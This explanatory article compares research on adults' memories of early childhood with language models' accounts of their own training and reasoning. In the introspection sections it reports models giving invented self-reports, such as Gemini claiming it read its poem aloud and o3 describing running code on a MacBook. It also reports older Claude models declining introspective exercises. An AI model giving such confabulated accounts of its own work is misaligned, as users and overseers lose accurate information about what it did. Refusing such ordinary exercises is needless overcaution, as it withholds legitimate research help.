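# Early childhood memories and language models' accounts of their own training and reasoning

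## What does it mean for a person or a language model to recall its own past?

Childhood amnesia is the inability of most adults to recall events from roughly the first three years of life. In Western countries, adults' earliest reported memories date from age three and a half on average, according to *Manipulating the reported age in earliest memories in a Dutch community sample*. Freud described childhood amnesia more than a century ago and attributed it to repression. Pillemer (1998), in *What is remembered about early childhood events?*, contrasts that view with modern explanations based on changes in children's thinking during the preschool years and their conversations with their parents about the past.

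Adults lack episodic memories from those years. An episodic memory is a memory of a particular event as something one experienced, as opposed to knowledge that it happened. A woman may know from a scar and her family's stories that she broke her arm at two, and still not remember falling. Adults sometimes describe events from that age, but some of what they say may come from guesswork, general knowledge or family stories.

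Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, raise a similar problem. When asked how its developers trained it, or how it arrived at an answer a minute ago, a model produces a fluent first-person account. The account may well be correct, but it is a separate and harder question whether it came from any record of the training or the earlier computation.

Most of the human evidence comes from adults answering questions about their early childhood. *Learning to remember* points out that these interviews cannot show whether children have the same gap in memory, which is why the smaller body of studies on children matters. According to *Developmental Changes in Memory-Related Linguistic Skills and Their Relationship to Episodic Recall*, infants and two- to three-year-olds remember fairly well, so a failure to encode events cannot explain adults' amnesia for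 early childhood. Either the memories or the ability to retrieve them must change later.

### Remembering, reconstructing and confabulating

Psychologists have found that people assemble a memory when they need it, dropping some details and adding others. For instance, people who have looked at a picture of a scene often remember seeing a little more of the surroundings than the picture showed, and their additions usually match what was really there. Because of such findings, Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, rejects the idea that memory works by copying. Bernecker traces that idea from Plato, who compared memory to a block of wax that takes the imprint of a seal ring, through Augustine and Hume.

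Reconstruction means building an account of the past from general knowledge, inference and outside information. Ordinary remembering involves some reconstruction, so a person whose report contains it may still remember the event. The difficult cases are accounts that may be entirely reconstructed.

Confabulation is an unfounded account of one's past or one's reasons, given without intent to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a man with memory loss from frontal brain damage. Henry correctly reports that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he says, falsely, that they are adopted. Henry isn't lying, because he believes his story and doesn't know that it is unfounded. He fills the gap in his memory with whatever is plausible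 given what else he knows.

Many definitions make falsehood part of confabulation. Bortolotti and Bernecker both object that a confabulator can be right by accident. Bernecker cites an imaginary patient who has lost all access to the facts of his own life and who, when a doctor asks his age, happens to give the right number. The number is true and the patient has still confabulated. So there are two things to find out about any report, whether it is true and where it came from, and an answer to one does not settle the other. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, discusses a scheme by the philosopher Robins that crosses the two, and adds cases that the scheme left out:

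| | Accurate account | Inaccurate account |
|---|---|---|
| Draws on something retained from the event | Remembering | Misremembering |
| Draws on nothing retained from the event | Relearning, or a confabulation that happens to be true | Relearning from a faulty source, or a false confabulation |

In a standard laboratory task, people study a list of words on one theme and later misremember, recalling a word that fits the theme but was not on the list. Relearning occurs when someone reads an old diary entry and repeats its contents, including any errors, believing that they are remembering.

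Michaelian rejects the table's rows as a definition of remembering. He defends the simulation theory, which holds that the mind uses one system to picture past events, future events and events that never happened. This system can picture a future dinner without any trace of that dinner, so it could do the same for a past one. If the system is reliable and the picture is accurate, that counts as remembering. Bernecker replies that this leaves unexplained why memories match past events so well. On Bernecker's causal theory, remembering requires a memory trace, something the original experience left behind that helps to produce the present memory. The dispute is partly about what the word "remember" should cover. But anyone trying to tell recall from good reconstruction needs the causal condition, because on Michaelian's account a sufficiently reliable reconstruction can be recall.

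### How developers make a language model, and where it holds information

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed during a conversation.

Pretraining is the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus of books, news articles, computer code and web discussions. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model must learn a great deal to predict text well. For example, to continue a worked solution to 347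 × 28, it needs some grasp of how to multiply. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue whatever text it is given, whether a recipe, a forum argument or a speech by Barack Obama.

Post-training, a later stage of training on chosen dialogues, preferences and rewards, produces the assistant that users talk to. Developers give the model conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its weights again to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes such systems as "grown".

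When the finished model answers a question, it can draw on its weights or its context. The context is the text the model can read while it answers: the user's question, the conversation so far, any documents, and often a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the developer places at the start. *You Exist In The Long Context* likens the weights to long-term memory and the context to short-term memory. The comparison is useful but can mislead, because the weights may hold a fact without any trace of the document the model learned it from, just as a person can know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering the lesson.

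As a model processes its context, it also computes temporary internal values called activations. Later steps in the same conversation can draw on earlier activations, but these activations do not change the weights, and a new conversation starts without them. Before answering, a reasoning model also writes text called a reasoning trace, which is often hidden from the user. While the trace remains in the context, the model can read it like any other text. If the software removes the trace before the next question, the model can use only the context that remains.

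### Introspection and its cause

Introspection is a report about one's own state that the state itself causes, rather than one the speaker infers from public knowledge or their own visible output. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give a clear example of a report that fails this condition. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description had six steps, the last of them a revision in which the model supposedly "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no way of doing. The most likely source is the training data, in which many human writers describe how they work.

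A report about one's own past can be true without being a memory. People know their date of birth from their parents and a certificate, not from remembering being born. Lindsey (2026) gives a similar example for language models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model might correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" purely because training taught it that phrase, without having examined its own architecture. Lindsey therefore requires a description to be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, also separate accuracy from grounding. They call accuracy "faithfulness" and keep the word "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded.

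Researchers disagree about how direct the causal route must be. Comșa and Shanahan also asked an older Gemini model about its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. With the temperature low, the model noted that its recent responses had been consistent and focused, and concluded that the setting was probably low. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, since the setting affected the answer through the text. Lindsey's criteria exclude it, because the route runs through the model's own output and any reader of that output could have drawn the same conclusion. The definition above excludes it too, since the model seems to be in much the same position as a man who infers from a scar that he once fell but doesn't remember the fall.

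*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets an even stricter criterion, requiring that the model form a representation of its own state, such as "my answer was a guess", and that its report come from that representation. Lindsey has a similar criterion but offers only indirect evidence that models meet it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that results so far are mixed even on whether models have any special access to their own states.

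### "My grandmother" and "web text, then human feedback"

Suppose a woman's brother was born when she was two and a half. A psychologist asks who looked after her while their mother was in hospital (Usher and Neisser used the birth of a sibling in this way), and she correctly answers "my grandmother". Suppose someone also asks a language model how it was trained, and it correctly answers "on web text, then human feedback".

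The woman may remember her grandmother in the kitchen that week, or her mother may have told her about it years later. In *Forgotten Childhood* (Hamilton, 2015), the psychologist Carole Peterson says that people whose own memories start to fail rely on relatives, photo albums and videos to restore them. The woman may also have worked out that her grandmother was there, since she knows that her grandmother lived two streets away and her father worked nights. Or she may be going by what usually happens, since a grandmother is an obvious person to call. Several of these may have contributed, and she may be unable to say which.

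The model's answer has at least as many possible sources. Its pretraining corpus probably contained thousands of descriptions of how companies build language models, and it could repeat those like any other fact. Developers also supply text about the particular model. Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the character it intends Claude to have. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude generates training data from the document, some of it meant to help the model learn what the document contains. Anthropic has also trained models on generated texts about the constitution that resemble ordinary pretraining documents. The constitution states that Claude knows its character emerged through training, and that it may be unsure whether its introspective reports are accurate. So even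 when Claude says that its self-knowledge is limited, it could be repeating something it learned from a text.

The answer could also come from the system prompt or from the output of other models. The blog post *Model Identity and Statelessness* reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek long identified themselves as ChatGPT, and it treats this as evidence of heavy training on output from OpenAI's models. ChatGPT conversations copied across the web might have had the same effect. Either way, the models were repeating ChatGPT's description of itself. The remaining possibility is that the answer draws on some trace of the training process left in the weights.

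One way to sort these sources is to ask what would have changed the answer. If a neighbour had come instead, a woman relying on what usually happens would still say "my grandmother". A woman repeating her mother's story would say "a neighbour", because her mother knew who came. Her answer would depend on what happened even if she remembered none of it. Bernecker's condition is narrower, because it concerns the person's own earlier experience. It requires that she would not give her answer now if she had not noticed at the time who was there.

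Likewise, a language model recalls its training only if its answer would have changed with the training even if every written description of that training had stayed the same. It isn't enough that training caused the answer, because in a loose sense training causes everything a model outputs. Nor is it enough that different training would have led to a different answer, because the company's staff would also have described the training differently, and the model could be repeating their description.

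Even if these two answers are true, that is weak evidence that they come from memory, because grandmothers often do step in and most chatbots have gone through both pretraining and some training on human preferences. An outsider comparison is therefore useful. It compares a report with what someone who lacked the experience, or another model, would say. If strangers who know only the woman's age and family circumstances guess "grandmother" and are right as often as people in her position, the accuracy of such answers is no reason to think they come from memory.

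### Three ways a report can fail

Sometimes no record of an event exists, either because none formed or because it was later lost. A two-year-old may remember an event well but retain nothing of it twenty years later. Models can also describe events that never happened, and so left no record. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3, which had no laptop, sometimes described running code on its own MacBook Pro.

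In other cases a record exists, but the person or model does not retrieve it. The Wikipedia article *Childhood amnesia* distinguishes a memory's availability, meaning that it is intact in storage, from its accessibility, which depends on the circumstances in which a person tries to recall it. A smell or an old photograph may bring back something that a direct question did not. Atkinson and colleagues observed something comparable in a model they had trained to make choices according to hidden preferences. Partway through training, the model's choices followed the preferences closely but it described them poorly, so the information was in its weights but had little influence on what it reported.

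Finally, a person or model may retrieve a record but not report it. A witness who remembers a quarrel may say "I don't recall" to protect a friend, or leave out a scene for fear that nobody will believe it. Post-training can have a similar effect on models. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better. Some of the original models' poor results may therefore have come from a trained habit of declining rather than a lack of anything to report.

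## Do adults who report events from age two remember them?

Researchers who study early memory usually ask people for their first memory and how old they were at the time. People can get either answer wrong. Usher and Neisser (1993), in *Childhood Amnesia and the Beginnings of Memory for Four Early Life Events*, removed much of the doubt about age by asking about events that families can date: the birth of a younger sibling, a stay in hospital, a death in the family and a move to a new home. If a student's brother is two and a half years younger, she was two and a half when he was born, even if she misremembers her age.

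Usher and Neisser asked 222 students about these events, with questions such as who had looked after them while their mother was in hospital. The earliest age from which students could still recall an event was two for a hospital stay or a sibling's birth, and three for a death or a move. If the students really were remembering, some adults keep memories from well over a year before the average earliest memory.

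### Educated guesses

Loftus (1993) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Desperately seeking memories of the first few years of childhood*. She argued that the "bits and pieces" Usher and Neisser had collected might be educated guesses, general knowledge of what must have happened, or information the students acquired after age two, rather than episodic memories.

A man who had his tonsils out at two can report having a sore throat afterward without remembering it, because people generally know that the operation causes one. If he says that his mother slept in a chair by his bed, he may be repeating what she told him when he was ten.

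Usher and Neisser had also consulted mothers, who judged most of the memories accurate. This makes it unlikely that people simply made the memories up, but we would expect the same result under Loftus's hypothesis, because sensible guesses are often true and a mother who told her son about the chair will confirm it. She is also recalling events from more than a decade earlier, so she may accept an answer because it sounds right. *Early childhood memories* (1993) has the same limitation, as it found that adults who had been present at people's earliest remembered events confirmed most of the memories.

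Accuracy would mean more if we knew how often guesses were right. Suppose that a share *r* of the people who answer a question know the answer, and that the rest guess and are right with probability *g*. The share of correct answers is then

*a* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*, which gives *r* = (*a* − *g*)/(1 − *g*).

In a made-up example where 80% of answers are correct, 60% of the people knew the answer if guessers are right half the time, but only a third knew it if guessers are right 70% of the time. The mothers' judgements help to estimate *a* but not *g*. The people who "knew" also include those who had heard the answer from their family, so this calculation can correct for guesses but not for family stories.

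Usher and Neisser also found that students with more outside information about an event, such as family stories and photographs, recalled less if it had happened when they were two or three, but more if they had been four or five. If the students were repeating what they had learned later, those with more outside information should have recalled more, especially from the youngest ages, when their own memories would be weakest. The result at two and three therefore counts against this explanation.

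The link between outside information and poorer recall doesn't refute Loftus's hypothesis, because it could arise from how students keep track of their sources. A student who remembers hearing a story may say "I only know that from my mother" and claim no memory. Another who has forgotten hearing it may mistake the story for a memory and report no outside source. If researchers rely on students' own reports of what they have heard, these two students alone would make outside information appear to hinder recall. The result also doesn't count against the guesswork part of Loftus's hypothesis, since guessing requires no outside information. The pattern at ages four and five is ambiguous too. Family talk may preserve a real memory or add detail to a faint one, and parents may talk more about an event that their child clearly remembers.

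Loftus's suggestion that students were guessing also does not easily explain why they recalled births from age two but house moves only from age three. A move seems as easy to guess about as a birth, since a student could assume there were boxes, a van and two busy parents. A sceptic could answer that the particular questions about births were easier to guess. To check this, researchers need to know how people answer the questions when they have no memory of the event.

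### People who could not have remembered

Eacott and Crawley (1998), in *The Offset of Childhood Amnesia*, compared the answers of 69 adults asked about the birth of a sibling in early childhood with those of 57 others asked about a family birth they could not remember. The second group is a better comparison than strangers would be because they lacked only the experience of the birth. They had grown up with family stories and photographs, and they knew who usually helped out in a crisis.

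Among the 69, childhood amnesia for the birth ended abruptly before the age of two and a half. Most of their answers were accurate, but false memories appeared consistently. Eacott and Crawley concluded that the pattern of results in the two groups did not support the view that these people were mistaking knowledge about the birth for memory of it.

The steep rise in recall with age is probably the best evidence in the dispute. Families tell stories about a new baby whether the older child was two years and one month old or two years and eight months. The grandmother is just as likely to have helped at either age, so that answer is equally easy to guess. Very little about the guessing changes over those months, while the child changes a great deal. An older child may be more likely to say something funny about the baby that the family repeats for years, but this should make recall rise gradually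 unless such remarks began suddenly.

It seems likely that some adults remember a sibling's birth that happened when they were about two and a half. The evidence is weaker for the months just after the second birthday. Usher and Neisser's "age two" covers a year of rapid development, and much of the recall they found may be of events from later in that year. The comparison also can't show which individual answers are memories. A woman who answers "my grandmother" may remember the birth but still be guessing about that detail.

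Knowing when an event happened also doesn't establish when a memory linked to it was formed. The brother's birthday shows when he was born, but a remembered image of a baby in a cot could come from any week of the following year. Questions about the hospital stay itself reduce this problem, because nobody can answer them from a memory of an ordinary afternoon three months later.

### Why a consistent story may not be a memory

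People often trust a memory because they have always told it the same way. For *Memory for Early Life Events* (1999), Crawley and Eacott tested whether such consistency shows that a memory is real by asking both groups the same questions a year later. Those who had been two or three at the birth mostly gave substantially the same information as before, but those who could have no memory of the birth were also consistent.

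Adults can give the same account of an event from age two year after year without remembering it. A man who guesses that his grandmother came, because she lived two streets away, will still know that next year and make the same guess. Family stories also stay much the same from year to year, and he may remember his earlier answer. A stable account could therefore come from a settled belief just as well as from a memory of the event.

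In one group, adults who had only just turned two at the birth recalled less and answered less consistently than those who had been older. In the comparison group, consistency did not vary with age. This fits the idea that the older two-year-olds and the three-year-olds had kept some memory of the event, while those who had just turned two remembered little and partly improvised. The evidence is indirect, but mere repetition of family knowledge doesn't readily explain why consistency varied with age in the first group.

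Other researchers have asked people for their earliest memory, then asked again years later to see whether they choose the same one. Ece, Demiray and Gülgöz (2019), in *Consistency of Adults' Earliest Memories Across Two Years*, found that 56% of 84 adults in their twenties gave the same memory after two years. In a follow-up with 73 young adults, Gülgöz and Usta (2022), in *Consistency of earliest memories is related to direct retrieval*, found 56.5% agreement over two years, 56.2% over four and 53.4% over six. Nearly half the people changed their answer, but that share hardly grew with time. By contrast, adults in *Consistency of Earliest Memories*, a four-year study, named the same event almost every time, although only a few components of the event stayed the same from one telling to the next.

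Carole Peterson describes the earliest memory as a "moving target". According to *Earliest memories can start from the age of two-and-a-half*, the publisher's announcement of her work, people who have named their earliest memory and are then pressed for a few more often recall earlier ones, sometimes up to a year earlier. On this view, people have a pool of early memories and pick one when a researcher asks. Their choice may depend on what they think of first, so someone who later names a different earliest memory hasn't necessarily given up a false one.

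Gülgöz and Usta also found that people whose earliest memory came to mind directly, without a search, were more likely to give the same one again. That ease doesn't show that the memory is real, because a story someone has often told at family dinners also comes to mind directly.

### How old were they really?

People usually have to work out how old they were in a memory from other things they know, such as whether they had started school or which house they lived in, and these estimates are easy to shift. In an experiment in *Manipulating the reported age in earliest memories in a Dutch community sample*, 619 adults read three examples of early memories before describing their own. Some read examples from age one or two, others read examples from age five or six, and a control group read examples with no ages. Those who read the very early examples gave earlier ages for their own memories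 than the control group did, while the later examples made hardly any difference.

The same article describes an experiment with an even less personal cue. People who had just answered questions about news events, such as whether the Berlin Wall fell during their preschool years, reported earlier first memories than people who had done arithmetic. Strongly suggestive interviews can shift the reported age much further, and may plant memories of events that never happened. The milder experiments don't show whether cues such as reading about someone's second birthday lead people to date a familiar memory earlier or to think of a different memory from an earlier age.

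Peterson argues that adults and children usually think they were older at the time of their early memories than they really were. She reviewed studies with 992 participants and compared the memories of 697 of them with their parents' recollections. People tended to date events from their first few years about a year too late. Wang and Peterson (2016), in *The Fate of Childhood Memories*, also found that children re-interviewed over eight years dated some of the same memories more than a year later than they had at first. Peterson concludes that the average earliest memory comes from about age two and a half, a year earlier than the usual estimate.

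Ece and colleagues found no such shift on average. When they divided the memories at age four, people tended to give later dates the second time for memories from before that age, and earlier dates for those from after it. Random error alone could also produce this pattern. An unusually low first estimate is probably low partly by chance, so the next estimate will tend to be higher, and the reverse holds for a high one. These results therefore don't require a systematic bias, at least in young adults over a two-year interval.

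Parents make dating mistakes too, and Peterson says that the field now needs independently documented dates. Births already have them, which is a large part of why Usher and Neisser's approach is still useful. Dating errors also weaken a simple rule that many people apply, that a memory dated before three must be false and one dated after three is probably real. The memories that people date to three and a half may include a real one from two and a half and another that is only a family story about a toddler.

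### How many people report memories from before three?

*The distribution of early childhood memories* (Rubin, 2000) combined published data on more than 11,000 memories from age ten and younger. Some of the original researchers gave people a word and asked for any memory it brought to mind, some conducted interviews, and some had people list every early memory they could recall. In one listing study, students spent four hours a week on the task for twelve weeks.

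The results hardly varied with the method or the participants' sex or current age. Of the memories from before age eleven, 1.1% came from before age three. For memories up to age seven, where the data are best, Rubin fitted the curve *y* = 1/(3.08 + 241.25*e*^(−*t*)), in which *t* is the reported age in years and *y* is the share of memories from that age.

| Reported age | Share of memories up to age seven | Share given by the curve |
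|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| 6 | 27.0% | 27.2% |
| 7 | 30.1% | 30.3% |

The curve accounts for 99.6% of the variance, but it is least accurate at the ages when childhood amnesia is strongest. It predicts that about 4.3% of these memories come from before age three, and the actual figure is about half that. Early memories are rarer than the smooth rise through later childhood would suggest.

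This scarcity counts a little against Loftus. Families tell plenty of stories about babies and toddlers, and if people readily mistook such stories for memories, they would probably report more memories from those years. Some participants received instructions that biased them towards earlier memories, and they still dated only about 2% of their memories from the first decade to before age three. However, nobody checked the ages. Rubin also warns that the data are all American and consist only of counts, which reveal little about whether people felt they were recollecting an event or simply knew about it.

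Rubin's figures are consistent with Usher and Neisser's. An adult may have hundreds of memories from primary school and two from before the age of three, and may recall one of those two when asked directly about a brother's birth. *Remembering Early Childhood* similarly concludes that people can recall parts of their lives from between the ages of two and five, but less than from other periods.

### The BBC survey of first memories

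A much larger survey seemed to show that very early memories are common. Akhtar, Justice and colleagues (2018), in *Fictional First Memories*, asked listeners of a BBC radio series about memory to describe their first memory online. The memory had to be of a single event lasting no more than minutes or hours, and people had to be certain that they remembered it. It could not be based on a photograph, a family story or any source other than direct experience.

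According to the revised figures in the journal's abstract, *Fictional First Memories* surveyed 6,313 people about their first memory. Their average age in that memory was an unremarkable 3.15 years, but 2,479 of them (39%) said they had been two or younger, including 887 who said one or younger.

The survey's 39% and Rubin's 1.1% can both be right, because Rubin counted memories and the survey counted people, each of whom gave only their earliest memory. Someone with a hundred childhood memories, one of them from age two, would add one early memory and 99 later ones to a count like Rubin's. In the survey, the same person would belong to the early group.

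Akhtar and colleagues call these early reports "fictional", meaning that the events are largely imagined, though the people reporting them are sincere. They base this partly on earlier research suggesting that children under two cannot form full autobiographical memories, and partly on what people described. Some reported remembering the first time they walked, or wanting to tell their mother something before they could talk. People with these early memories were also more likely to see the scene from the outside, as in a photograph, though the survey can't show that photographs were the source.

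They also considered whether people had misdated memories from later childhood, and analysed the descriptions with text software. In the figures as first published, prams accounted for 52% of the memories from age two or younger. Memories from the next few years were about things like toys, school and holidays. If the early memories were misdated later ones, they reasoned, both groups should have described similar events.

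That reasoning is weak, because people use the content of a memory to date it. Someone who pictures herself in a pram will conclude that she was a baby. If she was actually three and tired after a long walk, her memory will be wrongly grouped with the early ones, making prams seem more typical of early memories. Akhtar and colleagues themselves say that people mostly infer the dates of their memories, so we should expect early and later memories to differ in content whether or not the dates are right.

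The survey's cut-off is a bigger problem. People gave their age in years, so "two" could presumably mean any age up to the day before a third birthday. About 1,600 of the 2,479 early memories came from people who answered "two", a quarter of everyone who took part. Some of them may have been two and a half or older at the time, and Eacott and Crawley found that adults could remember a sibling's birth from that age. Counting all these memories as fictional assumes an answer to the dispute that began in 1993. The case for calling a memory fictional is far stronger for the 887 people who chose one or younger, since nothing in the studies of dated births suggests that adults remember events from that age.

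Akhtar and colleagues found that 16% of the memories in the middle group were about the birth of a sibling, but none of the memories from age two or younger were. This should trouble defenders of memories from age two. Almost anyone can date a sibling's birth correctly, which is true of few other childhood events, so memories this early may be rarer among events with the most reliable dates. However, the survey let people choose what to describe. Usher and Neisser asked about the birth directly, which may prompt a memory that nobody would volunteer as their first.

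The respondents were also unusual because they had followed a radio series about memory and chosen to fill in a questionnaire. Older respondents reported memories from an average age of 3.16 years, compared with 3.56 for those aged 25 or under. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that people in middle age have a fuller life story and extend it back into infancy. The 39% figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of the rate for adults in general.

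Bauer, Baker-Ward and colleagues (2019) criticized Akhtar and colleagues in *Evidence Against Depiction as Fiction*. As Akhtar and colleagues describe it, Bauer's group accused them of claiming that infants and young children have no memory. Akhtar and colleagues replied in *What are Autobiographical Memories?* that their claim was narrower. They had said that young children can keep fragments of experience but mostly do not have conceptually rich memories like those of adults. Adults who give rich accounts of events from about age three or earlier are often embellishing poorly remembered details with family stories and other facts.

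This is much closer to Usher and Neisser than the word "fictional" suggests, since it allows that something from the original experience may survive. It also makes the question harder to settle with a questionnaire. For example, a woman might have kept one real image from the week her brother was born, of a blue apron at eye level. When a psychologist asks who looked after her that week, she says "my grandmother" because she knows her grandmother wore aprons. Her mother confirms the answer. A memory helped her answer correctly, but she inferred that her grandmother looked after her and did not remember it.

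## How do guesses and family stories come to feel like memories?

A woman who remembers a blue apron and infers that her grandmother was wearing it may never notice the inference. She pictures a kitchen, the apron and her grandmother's face. The face seems as real to her as the apron she actually saw, although she added the face later.

To tell them apart, she would have to judge where each part of the picture came from. Psychologists call this source monitoring, and people do it all the time, such as when they wonder whether they took a pill this morning or only thought about taking it. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, argue that memories don't usually come with a label giving their origin, so people have to decide it. They go by a memory's qualities, such as how vivid and detailed it is, and by how well it fits with what else they know. Someone who recalls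 a conversation with a person they have never met can conclude that they imagined it. How strictly people judge also depends on their purpose, so they might accept a story at a family dinner that they would question when testifying in court.

Judging in this way usually works, because events people have lived through tend to leave more detailed images than events they have only thought about. It fails when someone imagines an event in detail. Suppose the woman remembers nothing from that week, and a cousin asks who looked after her. She guesses that it was her grandmother and pictures her at the stove. The picture is detailed from the start, because she has seen that kitchen hundreds of times. When the subject comes up a year later, the picture returns more easily, perhaps with the smell of soup added. She is unlikely to remember guessing, since nothing made that moment memorable. By the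 time a psychologist asks, the picture is vivid, comes to mind at once and fits everything she knows about her family, so she reports it as a memory.

Family stories can turn into memories in the same way. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget vividly remembered someone trying to kidnap him from his pram. According to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, his former nurse wrote to his parents when he was about fifteen and confessed that she had made up the story and faked her scratches. Piaget concluded that he must have heard the story as a child and projected it into his memory. Before she confessed, his parents would have confirmed the memory to a researcher, because they believed her.

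Sometimes a plain question is enough to prompt a false memory. Lindsay and Read's *Adults' Memories of Long-past Events* describes surveys that asked adults whether they had seen a cigarette advertisement on television as young children. American and Canadian channels stopped showing them in 1971. More than half of the respondents born after that said they had seen one, and about a third of respondents said they remembered it. In the survey with the widest age range, people born after the ban were as likely as older people to claim such a memory. A few may have seen the advertisements abroad, but Lindsay and Read suspect that most were drawing on other television commercials, cigarette advertisements in magazines, and films in which people smoked.

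In this outsider comparison, people who almost certainly lacked the experience claimed to remember it as often as people who probably had it. Seeing an advertisement is a trivial experience, though, and the question asked for no details. When Eacott and Crawley made a similar comparison for the birth of a sibling, the two groups' answers did differ.

### Planting a childhood memory

Researchers can also invent a childhood event, tell an adult that it happened, and see whether the adult comes to remember it. One of Elizabeth Loftus's students tried this on his fourteen-year-old brother, Chris. The student gave Chris short descriptions of four childhood events, one of which, getting lost in a shopping mall at age five, was made up. For five days Chris wrote down whatever he could remember. A few weeks later, according to the Exploratorium, he described in detail being lost and rated the clarity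 of the memory at eight out of eleven, his second-highest rating. When he learned that one of the four events was false, he guessed that it was one of the real ones.

In *The Formation of False Memories*, Loftus and Pickrell (1995) used the same story with 24 people, who filled in a booklet and then had two interviews. Six of them (25%) reported a full or partial memory of getting lost. Loftus and Pickrell offered this as proof that such memories are possible, but said they could not estimate how many people would form one.

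In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 adults. They asked an older relative of each person for some real childhood events and for details of a typical family shopping trip, which they used to make the false story convincing. They excluded another 63 people whose relatives thought they might really have got lost. Participants believed the relative had supplied all the stories. One participant read a false story about running ahead to the sweets aisle of Dunnes Stores in Charleville at age five, losing sight of their mother and crying until an elderly lady came to help.

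In the booklet, 15% of participants reported some memory of the false event. The figure rose to 19% at an interview one to two weeks later and to 35% at a second interview. The interviewers had encouraged people to keep thinking and to imagine what might have happened. One participant, who had remembered nothing at the previous interview, now described running down some stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman in a navy skirt. The participant found it strange to remember the skirt.

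We would expect this if people imagine an event repeatedly and the picture gains detail each time. However, reports of the real events also increased, from 75% in the booklet to 87% at the second interview, so a memory that appears only after repeated questioning isn't necessarily false.

Photographs can provide detail that people would otherwise have to imagine. Lindsay and Read describe an experiment they ran with Kimberley Wade and Maryanne Garry in 2002. They pasted a childhood picture of each participant into a photograph of a hot-air balloon, after a relative had confirmed that the participant had never ridden in one. After two interviews in person and one by telephone, 10 of the 20 participants reported memories of the ride. Lindsay and Read point out that few people come across doctored photographs of their own childhood, but think that ordinary family albums could also contribute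 to false memories when someone looks through them with a suggested event in mind.

Lindsay and Read also combined the results of eight published studies in which researchers described a false childhood event to participants and said it came from a relative. Of 374 participants, 116 (31%) had formed a partial or complete false memory, but the studies used different standards for what counted as one. In 2017, Scoboria and colleagues therefore rescored the interview transcripts of eight studies using a single scheme. Those studies had 423 participants in total, according to The Skeptic's *Replicating a classic false memory study*. Scoboria and colleagues classified about 30% of participants as having false memories, and found that another 23% had accepted the false information to some degree.

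### How many of these were memories?

All these rates depend on what researchers count as a memory. Murphy and colleagues counted a memory as partial if a person seemed to remember even a minor part of the false event. Speculation alone did not count. By that standard, 43 of the 123 participants had a false memory, but 33 of those 43 had only a partial one.

Before revealing that one event was false, Murphy and colleagues also asked the participants whether they remembered getting lost. Only 14% said they did. Another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. In a separate test, about a thousand mock jurors read extracts from the interviews and thought the speaker was describing a memory 39% of the time.

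In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin reanalysed the transcripts of the 43 people. They divided the false story into six core details: being about five, being lost for some time, crying, an older woman's help, the reunion with the family, and the particular shop. Nobody recalled all six, and the average was fewer than two. Of those said to have a partial memory, 58% did not recall being lost.

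Half of the 43 had really got lost on some other occasion or had been through something similar. Andrews and Brewin write in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* that these people clearly distinguished the real event from the suggested one. One said getting lost in the shop had been "a regular occurrence", but didn't really remember the suggested occasion. When Andrews and Brewin excluded such cases and required more of the core details, they found five false memories.

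| Standard applied to the Irish experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants say they remember the event or believe it happened | 66% |
| Mock jurors think the speaker remembers it | 39% of judgements |
| Researchers see a full or partial memory | 35% |
| Participants say they remember it | 14% |
| Researchers see a full memory | 8% |
| Reanalysis using core details and excluding similar real events | 4% |

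Wade and other memory researchers objected to the lowest figure in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025). They argued that because people reconstruct their memories, we should expect a false memory to include remnants of real ones, general knowledge and speculation. They are right that a mixed report can still be a false memory. One person in the Irish experiment had only a vague memory of the elderly lady being really nice and of the relief of being back with their mother. This person didn't mention being lost, but the researchers had invented the lady, so a rule that requires people to recall being lost would miss this case.

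But the reply also describes the 35% as having developed "false beliefs or memories", which concedes much of what was in dispute, since a person can believe a relative's story without seeming to remember the event. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, point out that neither side's scoring is very reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between coders and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, scores were as low as 0.60 in the original analysis and 0.49 in the reanalysis. Researchers usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8.

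The participants' own answers seem the best guide to how a suggestion comes to feel like a memory, since the participants are the ones who know how it feels. Even the 14% overstates the effect of the interviews, because 8 of the 17 people it represents had already reported a memory in the booklet, before anyone interviewed them. Those 8 may have formed a false memory as soon as they read the story, or in some cases their relative may have forgotten a real incident. Of the 105 people who reported no memory in the booklet, 9 said at the end that they remembered the event.

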